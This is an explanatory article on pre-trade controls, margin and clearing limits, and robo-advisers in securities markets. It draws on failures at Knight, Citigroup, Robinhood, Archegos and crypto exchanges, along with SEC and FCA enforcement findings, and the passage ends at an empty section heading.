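Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in August 2012. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. Knight assessed its controls before that deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The SEC later found that Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and had not considered what would happen if its order router malfunctioned.

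The rule covers every broker that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that lend their access to customers, according to the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). Some brokers had previously let fast-trading customers send orders straight to exchanges without checking them. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the customer or the broker itself. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. These financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker can't rely on a hedge fund to check the fund's own orders.

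The rule sets no numerical limits. It requires only that limits be "appropriate", and each broker decides what that means. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, expects firms to base that certification on periodic tests, according to its *Market Access Rule*.

The EU's version is more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which the industry still calls by its draft name, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

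### What each control checks

| Control | What it checks | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order's price against a reference price | Before the order leaves the firm |
| Order-size cap | The number of shares in an order, or their value | Before the order leaves the firm |
| Message limit | How many orders, changes and cancellations a system sends | The firm's connection to the exchange |
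| Repeat limit | How many times a strategy has run without a person stepping in | Inside the trading system |
| Aggregate exposure limit | Total positions and open orders of a customer or the whole firm | Before the order leaves, using firm-wide records |
| Real-time alert | Breached limits and signs of disorderly trading | Traders' and risk staff's screens, during trading |
| Kill switch | Nothing by itself; it cancels unfilled orders | Every exchange the firm is connected to |
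| Testing | Whether software behaves as intended, including under stress | A separate test system, before release |
| Staged release | Whether the software behaves the same way in a real market | The live market, under tight limits |
| Annual review | Whether the other controls exist and work | Risk staff, internal auditors and senior management |

A price collar of 5% around a market price of $50 would reject an order to buy at $60, but a size cap is needed to reject an order for a million shares at $50. Neither would have helped much at Knight, where the router sent too many small orders and the average trade was for about 100 shares at close to the market price.

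In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms to apply size limits to both parent and child orders, and to keep a running total of the child orders so that together they can't exceed the parent. Knight's router had lost its running-total check in 2005.

Firms can set these limits as soft blocks, which a trader can override, or hard blocks, which a trader can't. In ESMA's view, even a second person's consent isn't enough to override a hard block, and any change to its limit should involve risk and compliance staff.

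### A limit applied to Knight's fault

Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales added up to a gross position of about $6.65 billion, which grew by about $148 million a minute on average. The firm's loss was about 6.9% of the total. If losses grow in proportion to positions, then

time until the limit acts = limit ÷ $148 million per minute

loss = limit × 6.9%

| Limit on gross positions | Time until it acts | Approximate loss |
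|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| $2 billion | 13.5 minutes | $138 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The proportional estimate is probably too high for the smaller limits, because Knight moved prices further as it kept trading. The SEC found that in 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. A position a tenth of the size would have moved prices less and cost less per share to sell.

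But Knight might never have reached a $500 million limit on its *net* position, because its purchases and short sales nearly offset each other. A limit must also count orders that haven't traded yet. Otherwise, a fast system can send billions of dollars of orders before the first trades appear in its records. Knight's position limits for its trading groups didn't count these orders.

A low limit will sometimes block legitimate orders, and a broker that handles a tenth of US share trading can't let that happen to its customers every busy morning. A sensible compromise is a generous limit for the whole firm and much tighter ones for individual accounts, especially an account like the one at Knight that collected trades the firm's systems couldn't match to any order.

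### Testing, release and the kill switch

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, a firm must test its trading software on a system separate from the live one. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each release, and the firm must record who made each change and who approved it. Before the software goes live, the firm must set limits on how many securities the software can trade, how many exchanges it can use, the orders it can send and the positions it can build.

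Knight installed its new code in stages, a few servers at a time. But the orders the code was written for didn't arrive until 1 August, when installation was supposedly complete, so installing it in stages tested very little. In a staged release in the European sense, Knight would have sent a handful of these orders through first and compared the results with what customers had asked for.

Once a year, European firms must check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This tests capacity and wouldn't necessarily find a fault like Knight's.

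The regulation also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of the firm's unfilled orders immediately, on any or all exchanges. To cancel selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind every order. Cancelling doesn't reverse completed trades or stop the software from sending new orders, so at Knight it would have achieved little unless somebody had also disconnected the router. The regulation covers switching off the software separately, in its testing requirements.

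A kill switch also needs either someone willing to use it or an automatic trigger. The regulation requires compliance staff to be able to operate the switch themselves or to be in contact at all times with whoever can. That should shorten the argument about whether to stop trading, but it can't eliminate it.

### Exchanges and futures markets

Regulation SCI (for "systems compliance and integrity"), which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges and clearing houses in US securities markets to test the capacity and security of their systems, keep backups and report serious faults to the SEC. It also covers some large trading venues that aren't exchanges, but not brokers like Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

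The CFTC also proposed detailed rules for futures traders. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have made more trading firms register, prescribed controls on their orders, and let the agency inspect their source code without a subpoena. Firms regard that code as their most valuable secret, and they strongly opposed letting the agency inspect it this way. In 2020 the CFTC dropped the proposal and adopted three broad principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, put its own pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

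Principles are attractive because detailed rules about software go out of date quickly. The weakness of this set is that an exchange sees only the orders sent to it. It can stop a firm from flooding its own market, but it can't add up the positions the firm is building elsewhere.

### Everbright

A year after Knight's failure, the Chinese broker Everbright Securities had a similar one. On 16 August 2013, its faulty arbitrage software sent orders to buy about 23.4 billion yuan of shares within seconds. About 7.3 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) of those orders went through, and the main Shanghai index briefly jumped by more than 5%. The China Securities Regulatory Commission found that the software had not properly applied one of the simplest exposure limits, a check of orders against the money available.

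That afternoon, before telling the market what had happened, Everbright sold index futures and fund shares to reduce its risk. The commission treated these sales as insider trading and imposed penalties of about 523 million yuan. A pre-trade control could have prevented the morning's purchases, but people decided to make the afternoon's sales, so the firm also needed a plan for what its staff could do after an accident.

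### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Knight and Everbright each lacked a basic check. Citigroup had dozens of controls on 2 May 2022, and many of them worked.

That morning, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order-entry screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked one field that should have shown the true value. But a data feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

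A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single stocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
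| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still live when the trader cancelled | 42 | about $25 billion |

The trader cancelled the basket 14 minutes after sending it, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

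Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of the $444 billion, 24 times what the trader had intended. The controls were not the only reason the other 99.7% went unsold. The seven rejected orders failed because of missing data and markets closed for a holiday. The execution algorithm was a VWAP schedule that spread the sale over the whole day, so most of the shares hadn't come up for sale yet. If the trader had chosen a faster algorithm, the same controls could have let through much more.

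The loss was about 3.4% of the amount sold, half Knight's rate. At 3.4%, the $500 million limit in the earlier example would have meant a loss of about $17 million instead of $35 million.

Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion since 2013, but London had no block on a basket's total value until the firm added one 11 days after the accident. London's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, so many parts of a basket could pass even when its total value was absurd. London also lacked a hard block that compared each order with the stock's usual daily volume. Either block would have stopped the whole basket, but the volume comparison is better at catching smaller mistakes, because a basket accidentally entered at $3 billion would still pass a $4 billion limit.

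One control that did trigger was set too loosely. It suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived, but staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the accident.

Human monitoring did worse than the software. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't escalate them. Its staff were phoning colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's system filtered out most of the suspension alerts, and the team sent an email about the rest 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader had found the error alone, after noticing that a risk screen showed a large short position instead of a long one.

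The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes repeated warnings since 2018. In one earlier accident, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the trades should have cancelled out. The exchange's size limit worked properly and rejected both orders, but staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent it again. The first part traded without a matching sale. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

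Citigroup had also tested its systems one at a time and never tested an order's path through all of them. Such a test might have shown that a missing price in one system disabled a warning in another. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, after a discount for settling. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority.

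### What supervisors have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. But some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, some firms' simulations covered too few market scenarios, and some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations. The FCA required formal attestations of progress from two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

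This is fairly reassuring, but the review relied on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. Knight had also been satisfied with its own paperwork. It is easier to confirm from documents that a limit exists than that it is set at the right level, and Citigroup's failures were partly due to limits set at the wrong level.

European regulators carried out their own joint exercise in 2024, prompted by the crash of May 2022. They found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA responded with a non-binding briefing, several passages of which seem to address faults in Citigroup's system. The briefing recommends, for instance, that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. It also says that the head of a trading desk can't count as an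 independent monitor of that desk.

In its review, the FCA doesn't mention AI and asks only that testing keep pace with "technological advancements". ESMA addresses AI directly in its briefing, noting that some firms use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human involvement. ESMA expects firms to consider the whole range of signals such a model might produce when they set their limits. Retraining a model may count as a material change, which requires new tests, and firms should watch for small recalibrations that add up to a large untested change. They must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

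Most of the pre-trade controls carry over to AI easily. A $500 million limit works the same way whether the order came from a neural network, a formula or a trader's typing error. Testing is harder to adapt, because a firm can't list in advance every signal a frequently retrained model might send. Firms that use such models therefore have more reason to keep their hard limits tight. Those limits will catch an order that is far too large, but not a series of normal-sized trades that are bad investments.

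## Credit limits, margin and clearing: how much capital an algorithm can reach

A trading firm sets its own order limits, and Knight and Citigroup both set them badly. A firm has less control over how much it can borrow. Brokers, banks and clearing houses lose money when a firm can't pay for its trades, so they cap its positions, whether a person or a program chose the trades.

### From the client to the clearing house

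Suppose a fund's software buys stock index futures through the fund's account with a broker. The broker is either a member of the clearing house, called a clearing member, or pays a firm that is. If the fund can't cover a loss, the clearing member still owes that money to the clearing house.

Everyone in this chain therefore asks for margin. Initial margin is the amount a trader must put up to open a position. The clearing house then settles gains and losses in cash at least once a day, through payments called variation margin, so unpaid losses can't build up for weeks. On some futures exchanges, a clearing member can also set a credit limit for each customer, and the exchange automatically rejects orders that would exceed it. This gives the member some protection if a broker's own pre-trade checks fail.

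When a member defaults, the clearing house takes over its positions and sells or auctions them. Any loss comes first out of the member's margin and its contribution to a shared fund. After that, the clearing house typically uses some of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions. Members can therefore lose money because of customers they have never dealt with.

### What a deposit buys

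The basic limit is

maximum position = equity ÷ margin rate

where equity is what the trader would have left after closing every position and repaying every debt. With $10 million of equity and a 5% margin rate, the trader can hold $200 million of futures. If prices then fall 2%, the trader loses $4 million and has $6 million left. The position is now worth $196 million and requires $9.8 million of margin. The trader must add $3.8 million or cut the position to $120 million.

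Cutting it means selling $76 million of futures because of a $4 million loss. For a trader who starts at the limit,

forced sale = loss × (1 ÷ margin rate − 1)

At a 5% margin rate, each dollar lost forces $19 of sales. At 50%, it forces only $1.

| Price change | Equity, $ million | Position | Allowed at 5% margin | Allowed at 8% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | 14 | 204 | 280 | 175 |
| None | 10 | 200 | 200 | 125 |
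| −2% | 6 | 196 | 120 | 75 |
| −4% | 2 | 192 | 40 | 25 |

After a 2% gain, the trader can buy another $76 million of futures without anyone deciding to lend more. The cap is highest after a run of profits, which may also be when prices have the furthest to fall.

The last column matters because margin rates usually depend on recent volatility and so tend to rise in a crisis. If the clearing house raises the rate to 8% after the 2% fall, the trader has to sell $121 million instead of $76 million. The higher rate protects the clearing house against further price falls, but makes them more likely if many traders have to sell at once. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that margin calls amplified the market shock of 5 August 2024, according to Risk.net's *Triggers of August market ‘flare-up’ still in place, BIS warns*.

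A trader who always holds the largest position allowed, here 20 times the trader's equity, is following the rule that portfolio insurers used in 1987, with a floor of zero and a multiple of 20. If prices fall more than 5% before the trader sells anything, the equity is gone and others bear the remaining losses. The lender imposes this rule on a leveraged trader, as quantitative funds found in August 2007, whereas the portfolio insurers' clients had chosen theirs.

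Leverage limits vary widely between markets. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) puts the maximum at around 10 to 15 times for index futures at CME and up to 125 times on crypto exchanges. At those limits, $10 million could control $100 million to $150 million of index futures, or $1.25 billion of crypto futures, where a 0.8% fall in price would wipe out the $10 million.

### Robinhood and the clearing house

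A customer with plenty of money can still be restricted by a limit that applies to someone else. In late January 2021, small investors rushed to buy shares in GameStop, a video game retailer that had become popular on social media. The price rose more than 530% in three days, according to *Testimony of Vladimir Tenev* (Tenev, 2021), which Robinhood's chief executive gave to Congress the next month.

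US share trades then took two business days to settle. During that time, Robinhood's clearing subsidiary had to keep some of the firm's own money, not its customers', on deposit at the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). The deposit depended on the size and volatility of the unsettled trades, and was larger when customers were mostly buying. By 27 January, Robinhood was making customers pay for GameStop shares entirely in cash, but their purchases still added to the deposit.

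On Monday 25 January, Robinhood's required deposit at NSCC was about $125 million. At 5:11 a.m. on Thursday, NSCC sent an automated notice that the requirement was now about $3.7 billion. Robinhood had already deposited $696 million of that. More than $2.2 billion of the total was an "excess capital premium charge", a penalty for members whose risk-based deposit exceeds their capital. Between 6:30 and 7:30, Robinhood's operations team decided to stop customers from buying GameStop and several other stocks, though they could still sell. Shortly after 9:00, NSCC waived the penalty. This reduced the requirement to $1.4 billion, and Robinhood deposited another $737 million.

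Tenev told Congress that the restrictions were necessary to meet the deposit requirements. A formula had produced the demand, and about four hours later, on the morning of the restrictions, NSCC officials overrode it by waiving $9.7 billion of penalties for six firms, only two of which had asked for relief. The officials feared that several members would default together, which would have forced NSCC to liquidate those members' trades and perhaps to charge the surviving members for the losses. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded in 2022 that Robinhood would have defaulted without the waiver.

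The waiver was probably sensible on the day, but it weakened a penalty meant to discourage firms from operating with too little capital. From January 2019 to mid-February 2021, NSCC applied the charge in full 78% of the time, but it was more likely to waive the largest charges. For Instinet, a broker owned by the Japanese bank Nomura, it calculated charges of $67 billion in total and applied $17 billion. Robinhood's brokerage president, David Dusseault, said the firm was too big for NSCC "to actually shut us down". The committee's staff called the pattern a moral hazard, since firms may take more risk if they expect a waiver.

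Investors committed $3.4 billion to Robinhood within about four days. By the end of 2021, its clearing subsidiary had $2.8 billion of capital, 21 times what the SEC required, according to Robinhood's *January 28* (2022). US markets moved to next-day settlement in 2024, which DTCC had estimated could cut the volatility part of clearing deposits by 41%.

### Archegos and its lenders

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. People chose its trades, but an algorithm could have built the same positions under the margin terms its lenders gave it.

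Archegos made most of its bets through swaps. Typically, a bank buys and holds shares, pays the client any gain and collects any loss. The client posts margin and never owns the shares. According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), the bank required margin averaging 20% of the shares' value until 2019, when Archegos argued that another bank required less. Credit Suisse then cut its standard margin to 7.5%, so each $1 million of margin could support $13.3 million of shares instead of $5 million.

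Credit Suisse also fixed the margin in dollars at the start of each swap. If a client posts $7.5 million against $100 million of shares and the shares double, the same $7.5 million supports a $200 million position, so the margin falls from 7.5% to 3.75%. The client can also withdraw the gains and use them as margin for new purchases. Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March 2021, and Archegos defaulted a week later. In August 2020 the bank's software engineers had proposed a way to raise the margin on these swaps periodically, according to Risk.net's *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse*. The change would have cost $150,000, and the bank never approved it.

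No lender knew the total size of Archegos's positions. In early March, Credit Suisse had about $20 billion of exposure to Archegos, which had been worth $9.8 billion in mid-December, so its leverage looked like about 2:1. On 25 March, Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of equity, so the true ratio was at least 12:1.

Archegos probably misled Credit Suisse, but the bank had plenty of clues. In December, Archegos had disclosed that its five largest holdings equaled 175% of its net assets. In February, the bank's credit analyst for Archegos worried that the firm held the same positions at other banks and might have to sell if they raised their margins, but his superiors didn't insist on fuller figures.

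Credit Suisse also had its own limits. One capped its potential exposure to Archegos at $20 million, but by August 2020 the measured exposure was nearly $530 million. Archegos was also far over a second limit, based on a severe market crash, so the bank began testing it against a milder scenario called "Bad Week". Archegos failed that test as well. In February 2021 the engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion in margin if the bank applied the rules it already used for Archegos's ordinary share purchases, which adjusted the margin as the portfolio changed. The bank asked for $750 million and accepted $500 million. Risk staff had suggested asking for $1 billion, but the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

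Archegos's largest holding, ViacomCBS, began falling on 22 March, and another large holding dropped 20% two days later. On 25 March, Credit Suisse alone demanded more than $2.8 billion in margin. Archegos had already spent its cash on other banks' margin calls, and it asked all its lenders to wait while it sold its holdings gradually. They refused, because a bank that waited might have had to sell after others had driven prices down. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

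A clearing house for all these swaps would at least have seen the whole position and could have charged extra for its concentration. It might not have, given how NSCC treated its repeat offenders, but it would have had less reason to fear losing the client to a competitor.

### Forced closures in crypto, October 2025

Crypto exchanges often act as exchange, broker and clearing house at once. Their main product is the perpetual future, a contract with no expiry date. Regular payments between its buyers and sellers keep its price close to that of the underlying currency. When a trader's margin runs low, the exchange's software usually closes the position without waiting for the trader to add money.

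In Chitra's example, a trader puts up $1,000 to buy $10,000 of a currency, and the exchange closes the position after a 9% fall, when $100 of the trader's money remains. But if the price drops so abruptly that the exchange can sell only at 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200, and somebody else has to bear $200 of it. Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover such shortfalls. If the fund runs out, the exchange "auto-deleverages" by closing some profitable traders' positions on the other side of the market. Most exchanges choose whose positions to close by ranking traders on their profit multiplied by their leverage.

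On 10 October 2025, a threat of 100% US tariffs on China hit markets worldwide, and crypto fell hardest, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Crypto markets had no automatic trading halts like those on stock exchanges. Molly White wrote in her newsletter that Bitcoin lost at least a tenth of its value within minutes.

Exchanges force-closed $19 billion of positions, a record for one day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* reports only $9.89 billion by 3 a.m. UTC the next day, $6.93 billion of it in 40 minutes. The two figures presumably cover different exchanges and hours. On Binance, the largest exchange, many currencies appeared to trade far below their prices elsewhere. The company acknowledged "technical issues", according to Bloomberg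 Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025), and offered around $600 million in compensation. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the idea that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched".

Hyperliquid, a smaller exchange that publishes every trade, auto-deleveraged $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that this cost profitable traders $45 million to $52 million more than covering the shortfall required.

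Auto-deleveraging is especially dangerous for algorithms that hold offsetting positions. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of bitcoin and has sold $10 million of bitcoin futures, so that price changes cancel out. In a crash, the short futures position becomes very profitable, and the exchange may close it. The fund is then left with unprotected bitcoin in a falling market, even though it had enough margin and its software worked correctly.

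It is tempting to blame the whole crash on forced sales that pushed prices down and triggered more forced sales. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tested this with Hyperliquid's records. The key quantity is

*λ* = *k* × *ρ*

where *k* is the percentage fall in price caused by each dollar of forced selling, and *ρ* is the amount of further forced selling that each percentage point of decline triggers. If *λ* reaches 1, each dollar of forced selling leads to at least another dollar, and the process feeds itself. If it stays below 1, an initial amount *V* of forced selling grows to *V* ÷ (1 − *λ*) and stops.

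Garcia Seuma's main estimates of *λ* are only about 0.1 to 0.2. At that rate, $100 million of forced sales would lead to another $11 million to $25 million in forced sales. About 88% of the forced selling came in the first 30 minutes. Hyperliquid's backstop, which takes over failing positions, absorbed 63% of the forced selling outside the order book, so those positions didn't push the price down further at the time.

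This is good evidence against a runaway spiral on Hyperliquid. The initial shock, the many positions already close to their limits and the disappearance of buyers seem to have mattered more. But the measurement covers one exchange on one day, and it would not include closures on Binance triggered by Hyperliquid sales that lowered prices there. An exchange with a weaker backstop might also have had a much higher *λ*.

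Stéphane Reverre of LSEG, which sells clearing services, argues that many crypto venues have copied traditional margin but still lack a clear order for allocating losses. In a conventional clearing house, only the members bear losses left by a default, and customers have some protection from one another. Even there, traders can lose profits they thought they had made. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) recounts how soaring nickel prices threatened to exhaust the London Metal Exchange's default resources in March 2022. The exchange suspended the market and cancelled that day's trades.

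### New rules for small accounts

The best-known US limit on small traders was a $25,000 minimum balance. It generally applied to anyone who used a margin account to buy and sell the same security within a day four or more times in five business days. The rule kept most small investors' software from trading frequently on borrowed money. In early 2021, the median Robinhood account held about $240.

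FINRA applied to abolish the requirement in December 2025, and the SEC approved the application the following April in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026). The change took effect on 4 June 2026, but brokers have until 20 October 2027 to adopt it, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026).

Under the new rule, a broker must find the largest gap during the day between the margin an account needed and the equity it had. Suppose a customer with $5,000 buys $30,000 of shares and sells them an hour later. At a margin rate of 25%, the position needed $7,500, so the account was $2,500 short. A broker that monitors accounts in real time could block the purchase, but FINRA lets brokers do a single calculation at the end of the day, after the customer has already sold the shares.

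The customer must cover the shortfall as promptly as possible. Customers who habitually fail to do so, and leave a shortfall uncovered for five business days, face a freeze of up to 90 days on new borrowing and short sales. Shortfalls of up to $1,000 or 5% of the account's equity, whichever is smaller, don't count towards habitual failure.

The new rule fits the broker's risk better than a flat minimum did, but it limits only how much an account can hold at one time, not how often it trades. A program with $5,000 and a $20,000 cap could buy and sell the full amount 100 times in a day without exceeding the cap. If each round trip cost 0.05%, or $10, the customer would lose about $1,000, a fifth of the account, without receiving a margin call.

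## Robo-advisers and BlackRock's Aladdin

FINRA's new rule lets a small account trade all day, but many people who hand their savings to software want almost no trading. Robo-advisers serve these savers by choosing among a few funds and then mostly leaving the money alone. Aladdin, a platform owned by the asset manager BlackRock, instead serves professionals who make the decisions themselves, supplying the risk figures and order screens they use to run very large portfolios.

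### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client of a robo-adviser answers questions such as when she will need the money and what she would do if her account lost a fifth of its value. The service converts her answers into a risk score, then uses the score to set a target mix of stocks and bonds.

Most services base the second step on mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, according to D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*. The method looks for the portfolio with the highest value of

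expected return − (*A* ÷ 2) × variance

where *A* measures how much the client dislikes risk. If she can choose only between stocks and a safe asset, the answer is

share in stocks = extra return expected from stocks ÷ (*A* × variance of stocks)

Suppose the firm expects stocks to return 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 20% (a variance of 0.04). A client with an *A* of 2 should hold 62.5% in stocks, and a more cautious client with an *A* of 5 should hold 25%. If the firm expected an extra return of 4 points, the first client's share would drop to 50%. The firm's assumptions can therefore matter as much as the client's answers, and clients usually can't check those assumptions.

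Firms tend to keep their exact methods secret. D'Acunto and colleagues report that Wealthfront, one of the largest independent robo-advisers, estimates volatility from past prices and options. Its rival Betterment adapts the Black-Litterman method, which starts from the returns implied by market weights and then adjusts them. Both mostly buy exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like ordinary stocks.

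Once the software has bought the funds, its main job is rebalancing. Suppose a client deposits $10,000 with a target of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and the service rebalances when the mix is more than 5 percentage points off target. Stocks then rise 25% while bonds don't move. She now has $7,500 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds, so stocks make up 65.2% of the account. The software sells $600 of stocks to buy bonds. If she deposited another $1,000, the software could put all of it into bonds and get back to 60% stocks without selling anything.

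No person approves these trades, but approving them would take very little judgment, since anyone applying the constant-mix rule would make the same ones. That rule also makes a fund a natural buyer when portfolio insurers sell.

Tax-loss harvesting takes more work, and software can do it much more easily than a person can. Suppose an American client paid $5,000 for a fund that is now worth $4,000. The software sells it, records a $1,000 loss and immediately buys a similar fund, so she stays invested. If she has $1,000 of gains elsewhere, taxed at 15%, the loss saves her $150 this year. But the replacement fund cost only $4,000, so if it recovers to $5,000 and she sells it, she owes tax on a $1,000 gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from paying the tax later. If she invests the $150 at 5% a year for ten years, she earns about $94 before tax.

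She can also lose the benefit by accident. US tax law disallows the loss if she buys a substantially identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale, and the software has no record of what she buys at another broker. Wealthfront offers a version that holds individual stocks instead of a fund. Some stocks fall even in years when the index rises, so this version gives the software more losses to harvest.

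### What automated advice did to investors' results

D'Acunto and colleagues studied customers of an Indian broker that introduced an automated portfolio tool in July 2015. The tool loaded the stocks an investor already owned and could add up to 15 heavily traded ones that the broker had picked. It used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the best ratio of return to risk. The investor could place all the trades with one click or ignore the advice.

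The Indian tool divided the work between software and customer in almost the opposite way to Betterment and Wealthfront. It had more freedom over what to recommend, because it chose weights for individual stocks, but it could not act without the customer's approval. The median user used it only once, so the study is better evidence of the effect of rebalancing a portfolio once than of delegating it for years.

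Investors who had owned only one or two stocks benefited most. On average, they roughly doubled their number of stocks, their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Only about 38% of them held more stocks afterwards, so those who followed the advice must have added several each. Investors who had started with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer and traded more, but their returns didn't clearly change. Average trading fees across all users rose by about 15%, and the increase was significant only among investors who were already diversified. The broker offered the tool for free, but it earned extra fees mainly from customers whose returns had not clearly improved.

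The tool also reduced some well-known mistakes. Investors tend to sell their winning stocks too readily and hold on to their losers, which economists call the disposition effect. Before they tried the tool, the share of gains that users sold was about 2 percentage points higher than the share of losses, and this gap then shrank by about 30%. Their tendency to buy stocks that had just risen declined by only about 1%.

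People may try such a tool just when they have decided to sort out their finances, so their investing might have improved anyway. To account for this, the researchers looked at days when the broker's staff phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The disposition effect declined in this comparison too, but volatility no longer did.

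Even this test is imperfect, because the first group excludes people who answered but weren't interested, while the second includes people who would have said no. In the published version, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) report that even well-diversified investors had somewhat lower volatility after adopting the tool. There is fairly good evidence that the tool helped people with one or two stocks, but only weak evidence that it helped anyone else.

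*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) studied a large robo-adviser that combines software with human advisers, which is closer to the usual American service. Its clients had previously managed their own money. After joining, they held fewer individual stocks and actively managed funds and more low-cost index funds, and they no longer favoured their home market. Their returns improved relative to the risk they took, mainly because they took less risk. Utkus worked at Vanguard, a major seller of index funds, so he had an interest in the result, but it matches what standard theory would predict.

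Neither study is evidence that the software was good at predicting prices. A saver could get much of the same benefit from a single cheap fund that holds stocks and bonds in fixed proportions. Robo-advisers are useful mainly because many people don't buy such a fund on their own, although they could.

### Schwab's cash

Automated advice should remove the salesperson who recommends whatever pays the best commission, but the provider's employees still set the software's rules, so conflicts of interest can remain.

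Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as free of advisory and hidden fees. The portfolios held part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the money and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the company's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk.

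Keeping part of a client's account in cash that a bank lends out can cost the client more than an open fee would. For example, if a $50,000 account holds $5,000 in cash that pays 0.5%, when low-risk bonds would have paid 3%, the client gives up $125 a year. If the bank lends the $5,000 at 2.5%, it makes $100 before its costs. An open fee of 0.2% would have raised the same $100 and left the client $25 better off, and she could have compared it with other services' fees.

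The SEC accused three Schwab subsidiaries of misleading clients about why their portfolios held cash. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million civil penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab defended the product in *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, arguing that "cash is a key component of any sound investment strategy".

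The software presumably worked as intended. A client could answer every question honestly and get the portfolio that the rules prescribed, and the rules would still favour Schwab. A human adviser with a bad incentive has to persuade clients one at a time, whereas one setting at Schwab applied across a service that, by the company's own count, had hundreds of thousands of users. Automation also made the conduct easier to investigate, because the SEC could examine one allocation policy rather than thousands of conversations. The settlement required an independent consultant to review Schwab's disclosures, advertising and marketing for the service.

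### Which services lasted

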